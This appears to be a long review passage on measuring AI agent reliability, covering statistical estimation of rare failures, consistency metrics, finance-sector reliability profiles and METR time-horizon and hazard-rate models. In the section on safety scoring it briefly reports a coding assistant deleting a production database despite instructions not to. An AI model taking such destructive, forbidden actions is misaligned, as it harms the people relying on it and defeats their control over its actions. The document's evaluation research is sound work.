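The definition of success affects the results too. On one coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 tasks when only its first answer counted, and 49.4% when one correct answer out of three was enough. The second figure is relevant only to users who can tell which answer is correct, for example by running tests.

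### Tasks that do not start afresh

HIP-LLM's assumption that each task starts afresh rules out most agents and long conversations.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues examined what happens when this assumption fails. They asked a model 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, and the stored conversation grew to about 200 kilobytes. They then recalculated reliability with the BoolQ success rate set at 94.0% and 94.5% instead of 91.5%, and the results changed smoothly.

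This shows how the estimate changes with the success rate, but not what happens when failures cluster in a few sessions. Such clustering can make the formula badly wrong. The researchers suggest that future methods could model a hidden state of the conversation that can change from one task to the next, such as whether the language model has misunderstood the user.

### Uncertain use and unreliable judges

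These methods all depend on how well the test data represent real use. Suppose a company plans to use GPT-4o for a mix of the two kinds of reading question, and expects 30% to 50% of the questions to be like the exam questions. The model's success rate could be between 73% and 80%. A test of 3,000 questions would have a margin of sampling error of about 1.5 points, so collecting usage records would reduce the uncertainty more than adding test questions.

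They also need a trustworthy way to decide whether an answer is a failure. Dong and colleagues infer labels from nearby images, and benchmarks supply answer keys, but open-ended tasks usually need a person or another model as judge. If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Suppose a judge flags a share d of wrong answers and a share f of correct ones, and flags a share m of all answers in the test. The true failure probability is then

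(m − f) / (d − f)

A judge that flags 90% of wrong answers and 2% of correct ones, and 5% of answers overall, implies a failure probability of 3.4%.

The correction becomes unreliable when failures are rare. If the model fails on 1 in 1,000 answers, the same judge flags 2.09% of all answers, compared with 2% for a model that never fails. Telling these two rates apart would take nearly 100,000 answers, and the tester would also need to know the judge's false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

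### Estimating rare failures of language models

Rare failures matter because popular models handle so many requests. A model that receives 100 million requests a day and fails on 1 in 10 million will fail about 10 times a day. Measuring such a rate by ordinary sampling would require tens of millions of answers.

In several 2026 papers, including *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, researchers look for more efficient ways to estimate how often rare failures occur. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many partial answers and concentrate on those that seem most likely to end in a failure. They identify these from the model's internal activity, without training another model.

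An invented example shows why this saves effort. Suppose a model begins to comply with a dangerous request in 1 of 1,000 answers, and goes on to give usable instructions in 1 of 1,000 of those, so the failure probability is one in a million. A tester who generates 20,000 complete answers has a 98% chance of seeing no failures. Instead, the tester could generate 10,000 openings, of which about 10 would begin to comply, and then generate 1,000 continuations for each of those 10. About 10 of the 10,000 continuations would fail. Each continuation counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimate is 10 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one in a million.

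The estimate is still rough because it rests on about 10 openings. It also depends on the tester recognising which openings tend to lead to failure. If a failure usually follows an opening that looks harmless, the tester will spend little effort there and usually underestimate the risk. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

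*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a form of multilevel splitting, the technique that Dong and colleagues applied to images. It also examines how to compare estimation methods. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and a method estimates 1 in a million, the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the method understates the risk a thousandfold. The paper proposes a family of scores on which a method does best, on average, by giving the true probability. The paper also finds that an earlier approach tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because it treats parts of the model's internal activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

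Reliability estimates still depend on a good judge, even with more efficient sampling. If a failure occurs once in a million answers and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure in an ordinary sample.

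## Are more capable AI agents also more reliable?

The methods in the previous section estimate how often a model fails across a mix of tasks. A company that gives an AI agent the same job every day also needs to know whether the agent will do it correctly each time, which an average success rate does not show.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The steady agent always completes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing each task every time it tries.

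The measure pass^k distinguishes the steady agent from the erratic one. It is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If p is the agent's chance of completing a particular task, pass^k is the average of p^k. The steady agent's pass^5 is 0.80, because it completes 80 tasks every time and never completes the other 20. The erratic agent's pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

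Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It reverses the ranking, with the steady agent scoring 0.80 and the erratic agent 0.9997. Like the best-of-three coding score in the previous section, pass@k is useful only to users who can tell which result is correct. When every run has consequences, as when an agent issues refunds, pass^k is more relevant.

The steady agent is also easier to manage, because one trial of each task shows which 20 to give to somebody else. A successful trial by the erratic agent does not make its next attempt at that task more likely to succeed. But the difference between the agents matters only if users repeat tasks or know which ones the agent can do. Someone who brings five different tasks chosen at random has about a one in three chance of getting all five completed with either agent.

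### Twelve metrics for agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. They argue that engineers cannot yet apply the traditional definition of reliability to agents, because nobody has agreed what counts as a failure, which tasks agents will face or what conditions they will work in. Without claiming to replace that definition, they measure four kinds of behaviour that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

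| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
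| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools malfunction, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy on rephrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Probability that a success received higher confidence than a failure |
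| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The robustness ratios cannot exceed 1.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is the Brier score alone. Consistency is the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, with the two action metrics combined into one, so outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. An agent that raised its outcome consistency from 0.50 to 0.95, a large improvement for its users, would gain just 0.05 overall if nothing else changed.

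Rabanser and colleagues describe the metrics as independent of accuracy, but two of the main formulas depend on it. The steady agent has an outcome consistency of 1 and the erratic agent 0.36, as one would hope, but an agent that fails every task in every run also scores 1. A better model that completes one of those tasks in three runs out of five scores only 0.04 on that task. Consistency could therefore have improved slowly partly because models have begun to solve tasks they used to fail every time.

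The Brier score tends to move the other way. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91. Neither agent's confidence shows which tasks it will fail. These effects make the overall score hard to interpret and the separate metrics more useful.

### How the researchers tested 15 models

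The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. The second comes from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

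Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random choice of words, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on the provider's computers. They also had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the agent's actions and judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening their account.

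To test robustness to faults, the researchers made 20% of tool calls fail, mostly through timeouts, server errors and limits on the number of requests. But in the paper's outline of the code, the testing software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only 10.5% of the faults would get past all three retries, so the agent would see a fault on only about 2% of its calls.

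### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier than the open web does, though they accept that other differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap.

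Outcome consistency was low for every model. *New Paper*, the team's summary of an earlier preprint, put it between 30% and 75%. That range needs caution because, according to the published paper, readers found a mistake in how the preprint stated the calculation. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

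Most agents handled faults and changed data formats well, with scores close to 1 on τ-bench. Because they encountered few faults, this is weak evidence that they would handle a serious outage. Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different search.

Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, but all the agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench.

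Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it declined in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, accepting only the results an agent was most confident about worked no better for most models than choosing results at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company could not rely on most of these agents to flag the cases a person should check.

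Compliance also improved, and the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare.

Errors in a benchmark can distort these results. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 verified ones, almost every agent looked more predictable and safer on the verified set. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence appears overconfident.

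### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

but they report it separately, because averaging can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and causes a catastrophe on 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99. Including that in the average would raise the overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The researchers recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for it.

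The safety score has a similar weakness. It weights severity at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. An agent that deletes a company's production database on 1 in 1,000 tasks and otherwise follows every rule scores 1 − 0.001 × 1.0, or 0.999. An agent that commits a minor violation on 1 in 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.9975, which is worse. But if a lost database costs £1 million and a minor violation £10, the first agent causes an expected loss of £1,000 per task and the second 10 pence.

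Heavier weights would correct the ranking only if the test detected the deletion. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, and an agent that deletes the database once in 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of making all 130 without deleting it.

In 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues say that systematic evaluation with their metrics could have identified the weakness before release. That is doubtful, because a general benchmark of this size would probably miss a rare deletion. The evaluation could have caught the problem if the assistant deleted data often, or if testers had built situations likely to trigger a deletion.

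### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept that making agents more capable would be enough if they reached 100% accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from it and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Below that level, one agent can fail on the same tasks every time while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks from run to run. Developers can investigate a fixed set of failures and keep the agent away from those tasks, but they cannot do this if the failures change between runs.

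Whether consistency is desirable depends on the job. Someone asking for product name ideas does not want the same list every time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck when one of them is blocked. The researchers reply that users can change the weights or leave out metrics that do not suit their purpose. That is sensible for one company choosing an agent, but two companies that choose different weights cannot compare their overall scores.

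The researchers also acknowledge that the evidence is thin in places. They used only two benchmarks, each with one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). A different scaffold could produce a different pattern, and they plan to test widely used ones such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, one more success raises accuracy by almost four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers also list their use of a language model, GPT-4o, to judge safety as a limitation. It is older than most of the models it assessed, and its mistakes would affect the recorded number and severity of violations.

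### What later tests found

Other researchers have also found that agents often fail to repeat a success. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent that used GPT-5 to operate a computer completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The paper attributes such variation partly to randomness and partly to ambiguous instructions, which an agent can interpret differently each time.

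*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 benchmark tasks under the same conditions. The share of tasks with inconsistent results ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet completed 24 at least once in five attempts but only 12 every time. A single-run benchmark could count any of those 24 as a success.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of later models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. The agent had to ask a simulated customer for missing information and follow the company's policies. Software then checked that the right records, and no others, had changed.

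| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |

The average success rates of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by one percentage point, but Astra is more than twice as likely to complete a task 20 times in a row. This supports the view that accuracy does not determine reliability.

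The table also qualifies the finding that reliability has barely improved. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's average success rate rose by about a quarter, while its rate of success on all 20 attempts roughly quadrupled. This shows that a large gain in repeatability is possible within a year. Rabanser and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 but not Astra or Claude Opus 5, and their overall score might not have risen as fast, because the table covers different tasks from theirs and only one measure.

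The figures for 20 attempts are probably too high. Li and colleagues estimate them by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task completed in 19 of 20 attempts still counts as 0.36 of a success. If a task's true success rate is 90%, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 12%, but this method's average estimate would be 26%. Even so, the best model scored below 50%.

Many of the failed attempts also looked normal. The agent made valid changes to the records and ended the conversation properly, but it had changed the wrong thing or left something out. A company that monitored only error messages would miss these failures.

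*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, running each task three times. In one of its three categories, 11 of the agents never got a task right on all three attempts, and the best agent got 11% of tasks right all three times. The paper finds that these failures recur across attempts, so running the agent again would often produce another wrong answer. An agent that fails in the same way every time can score well on consistency, so buyers also need to see its success rate.

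### Reliability profiles in finance

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal for banks and other financial companies, published in September as a working draft for comment. It has no overall score, so it avoids the problems of using one. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The draft defines reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within its intended limits, which is closer to what safety engineers would call a safety requirement.

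A profile describes one agent as a particular company has set it up, including its tools and its access to data. The company must state how much the agent does without a person, what work it is for, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The draft sorts actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a file is at one end, while moving money and creating further agents are near the other.

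Hsu and colleagues adopt the metrics from Rabanser and colleagues but keep them separate. Before testing begins, the company sets minimum results, called floors. An agent that fails a safety floor cannot receive a profile, however well it performs on average. For example, an agent that completes 99% of payments correctly but tries to make a forbidden transfer would fail, although it might have passed if judged on its average.

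One of the draft's examples is an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering. It may read case files, draft a report and recommend what to do. It may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer, and an analyst must approve every decision. Its floors include requirements that it never attempt a forbidden action and never invent facts in its reports. The profile expires after a month, or sooner if the company changes the model, the tools or the controls.

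Profiles also differ in how much evidence supports them. At the first level, the company describes the agent from its own documents and settings, without running it. At the second, the company tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor tests it. If the evidence is stronger for some of the four parts than for others, the profile's main rating is that of the part with the weakest evidence.

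Setting floors in advance prevents a company from choosing a target after seeing the results, but the draft does not say how high most floors should be. It also does not say how many times to repeat a test, which determines how much a pass shows about reliability. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, 300 reports without an invented fact would support only the claim that the money-laundering agent invents facts in no more than 1 in 100 reports. If it handled 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of its daily reports could still contain invented facts. The bank would also have to repeat the test every month if it needed new evidence for each profile.

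Hsu and colleagues say their proposal is untested. They plan to try it on real agents to see whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same way, and which measures best predict real incidents.

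## Does an agent's chance of failing rise or fall as a task goes on?

An agent that reliably completes one-hour tasks may still fail most eight-hour ones. How quickly its success rate drops as tasks get longer depends on its hazard rate, the chance that it fails in the next moment if it hasn't failed so far. Researchers have tried to estimate the hazard rate from tests on tasks of different lengths.

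### METR's time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Task length is how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

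METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. This is a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, so statisticians call it log-logistic. With β = 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

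METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it uses. Even below 16 hours, data on long tasks are limited. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

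METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

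Most of the earlier tasks are self-contained and software can score the answers, so an agent's horizon on other work may be much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research.

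### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall as e^(−λt), where t is the task's length in human working time and λ is the constant failure rate, and the 50% horizon would be a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

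This would happen if a long task consisted of many small steps, the agent had to get every step right, and it could not recover from a mistake. The horizon for any other success probability p would be

50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

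A constant hazard rate did not fit people's results as well. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. Ord says that a constant hazard rate predicts 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4% and the gap is larger than he suggests. He thinks people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also notes that the data combine people of different abilities.

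### The falling-hazard model

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far) falls as a task goes on. This result persuaded Ord to change his view. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026) reports a shape parameter of about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people.

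If the hazard rate falls during a task, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. It does better on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones, than an agent with the same 50% horizon and a constant hazard rate. For users who need high reliability, the worse performance on short tasks matters more, because it shortens the 99% horizon.

Here is what different curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

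| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 3 hours | 7 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 22 seconds |

The last row uses the slope that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. All four curves have the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost 30. METR's data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted only slightly better than the Weibull. When both are fitted to the same data, the Weibull's 99% horizon is about 1/20 of the log-logistic's, and Ord concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

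METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If 1 in 50 tasks had a broken scoring program that rejected every answer, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Where difficulty varies this little with task length, a small change in the success rate changes the time horizon a lot, so extrapolating a smooth curve down to a few minutes or seconds is especially risky.

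The choice of curve also affects forecasts. Under a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon has to double about six times before the 99% horizon reaches the 50% horizon's original length. That would take about three and a half years if horizons doubled every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, and two years if they doubled every four months. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, it takes ten doublings, or about six years at the seven-month rate and three and a half years at the four-month rate. These figures assume that the shape stays the same as models improve.

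### Why differences between tasks look like a falling hazard rate

METR's curve compares different tasks, because nobody observes one task at several lengths. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 1 per hour.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
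| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% |

With a single constant hazard rate, an average success rate of 64% at one hour would imply 3% at eight hours. The actual average at eight hours is 22%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. The hazard rate does not fall during any task, but a researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that it does.

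Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao proves that it applies to the curves researchers have fitted. A suitable mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 1 or less. A mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates can produce the same curves. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations, because they predict the same success rate at every task length.

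Tasks that take people about the same time can differ a lot in how reliably an agent completes them. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In OpenAI's figures, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. At a constant rate, 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks would become about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35%. Differences between tasks could explain this, since its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

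### How repeated runs can separate the explanations

Zhao shows that running each task twice can supply the missing information. In the example above, the agent has a 67% chance of completing an easy four-hour task and a 2% chance of completing a hard one. The chance that two runs both succeed is 45% for the easy task and 0.03% for the hard one. If the hazard rate is constant, these are also the chances of completing an eight-hour task of the same difficulty once, because doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks.

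The same reasoning works when the hazard rate changes. Let Z be the difficulty of a task, s a time scale and k the Weibull shape within the task. The chance of one success is

e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

and the chance of two is the square of this, e^(−2Z(t/s)^k). Because 2t^k equals (2^(1/k) × t)^k, that is the chance of one success on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. If every length of task has the same mix of difficulties, the averages follow the same rule:

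chance of two successes at length t = chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t

The researcher therefore finds pass^2, the chance that two runs both succeed, for tasks of one length, and then finds the longer task length at which a single run has the same chance of success. If pass^2 for four-hour tasks equals the single-run success rate for eight-hour tasks, the hazard rate is constant. If the match is at 16 hours instead, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on (k = 0.5), and if it is at 5.7 hours, the hazard rate rises (k = 2).

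When two runs of a task usually have the same result, pass^2 is close to the single-run success rate, so the single-run rate soon falls to the level of pass^2. Large differences between tasks then explain why average success declines slowly, and the hazard rate within each task could still be rising.

Zhao also proves a version that does not assume a Weibull curve. If the average hazard rate within a task never rises, the matching length must be at least twice the original.

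### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's results, with about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. He reports 1/k, which is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, above 1 if it falls and below 1 if it rises. For Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.93, indicating a rising hazard rate. At that estimate, succeeding in both of two attempts at a task was about as likely as succeeding once on a task 1.4 times as long.

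Zhao found no evidence that hazard rates fall as a task goes on, since none of the main analyses gave an interval entirely above 1. For the most capable models (horizons of at least 100 minutes), many intervals were entirely below 1, which suggests that the rate rises.

That conclusion requires several assumptions:

- Separate runs of a task are independent, once its difficulty is taken into account.
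- The mix of difficulties is the same for short and long tasks.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to run again, and which runs to exclude, do not distort the results.
- The log-logistic curve describes single runs correctly.
- A task that takes a person one hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task.

These assumptions cannot be verified from METR's data. The first could fail if runs launched together shared a server problem. Their results would then agree too often, making a constant hazard rate look like a rising one. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. In the first release, the intervals for the five most capable models all stayed below 1. In the second, he could make this comparison for only five of the ten models, and three of those had intervals below 1. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 widened to 0.28–1.05.

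Results from the second release also depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten models had an interval entirely below 1. The typical value of 1/k across all models was 0.66 for the full set of tasks, 0.78 for those with measured times and 0.98 for those with estimated times. Because both subsets gave values closer to 1 than the full set did, combining the two kinds of task may create part of the apparent rise, although the groups of models were not identical.

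The proof that one curve cannot identify the hazard rate removes the main reason for believing that agents become less likely to fail as they work. The evidence that their hazard rate rises is weaker than this proof. Even if k is above 1, the cause may be that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths.

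### Experiments with longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested 10 models with publicly available weights on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would take to do them, and ran 23,392 attempts. With the standard scaffold, the average success rate was 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

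The researchers conclude that reliability declines faster than it would if each step had the same independent chance of failure, and they cite two of the weaker models as support. They assume that tasks in the 30-minute to 2-hour group have four times as many steps as those in the shortest group, so their baseline success rate for the average model is 0.76⁴, or about 34%. The actual average was 51%, and eight of the ten models did better than their own baselines. In the data as a whole, reliability therefore declines more slowly than the baseline.

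These results do not show a falling hazard rate either, because the shorter and longer tasks were different tasks. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. With credit for partly finished work, average scores in software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing they fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

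Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, comes closer to the experiment Zhao recommends, using artificial tasks whose number of steps the tester can set. In one, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and learns where each link leads only by inspecting it. The nine models are old or small by late-2026 standards, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents. Three of them had these results:

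| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of 8-step tasks but only 13% of 16-step tasks. If its hazard rate, the chance of failing at each step, were constant, it would have succeeded on 76% of the 16-step tasks. This suggests that the hazard rate rises, though each percentage appears to come from only about 15 attempts, and some failures were formatting errors, which became more common on longer tasks.

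Mittal nevertheless concludes that the success rate usually follows r^H, where r is the reliability of each step and H is the number of steps. This curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The paper gives an average r of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100. With r = 0.61, the formula instead gives about 2% for 8 steps and effectively zero for 100. No single value of r gives both projections, since 42% at 8 steps requires r = 0.90 and 24% at 100 steps requires r = 0.986.

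The paper does not explain the difference. Mittal may have calculated a projection for each model and task and then averaged the results. A few combinations with r close to 1 would keep that average up at 100 steps, as easy tasks do in METR's data. Whatever the explanation, the projections are unsuitable for estimating how a particular agent will perform.

### Do errors compound?

Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after their first error. The share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal interpreted as a sign that the hazard rate rises.

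If errors are permanent, a falling share of correct steps doesn't show that the hazard rate is rising. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first error at each of 15 steps, and every step after an error is also wrong. It would get 86% of the first five steps right but only 51% of the last five, because more runs would already have gone wrong, even though the hazard rate stayed at 5%. To measure the hazard rate at each step, Mittal would need to count only runs that were correct up to that step.

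Khanal and colleagues also argue that agents persist in their mistakes. They point out that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part of a task in 1% of attempts on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. These failures came too early to result from errors in earlier parts, so longer tasks may have been harder from the start. The researchers also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent starts using its tools in a disorganised way. DeepSeek V3 had one in 19% of attempts on the longest tasks, typically around the 17th action.

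Two common remedies did not help. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad for important observations, which lowered scores on longer tasks for six of the ten models and made little difference for the other four. In Mittal's experiments, shortening the record of earlier steps made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Both studies suggest that errors often persist in the agents they tested, but neither shows how often current agents find and correct their own mistakes.

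### Requirements for unattended agents

A company that leaves an agent to work alone needs to know how often it will complete jobs of a particular length. The agent's 50% horizon, the job length at which it succeeds half the time, is a poor guide to this. If the company will accept failure on 1 job in 100, an agent with a 12-hour horizon might be suitable for 10-minute jobs or only for 20-second ones, depending on how its success rate changes with job length.

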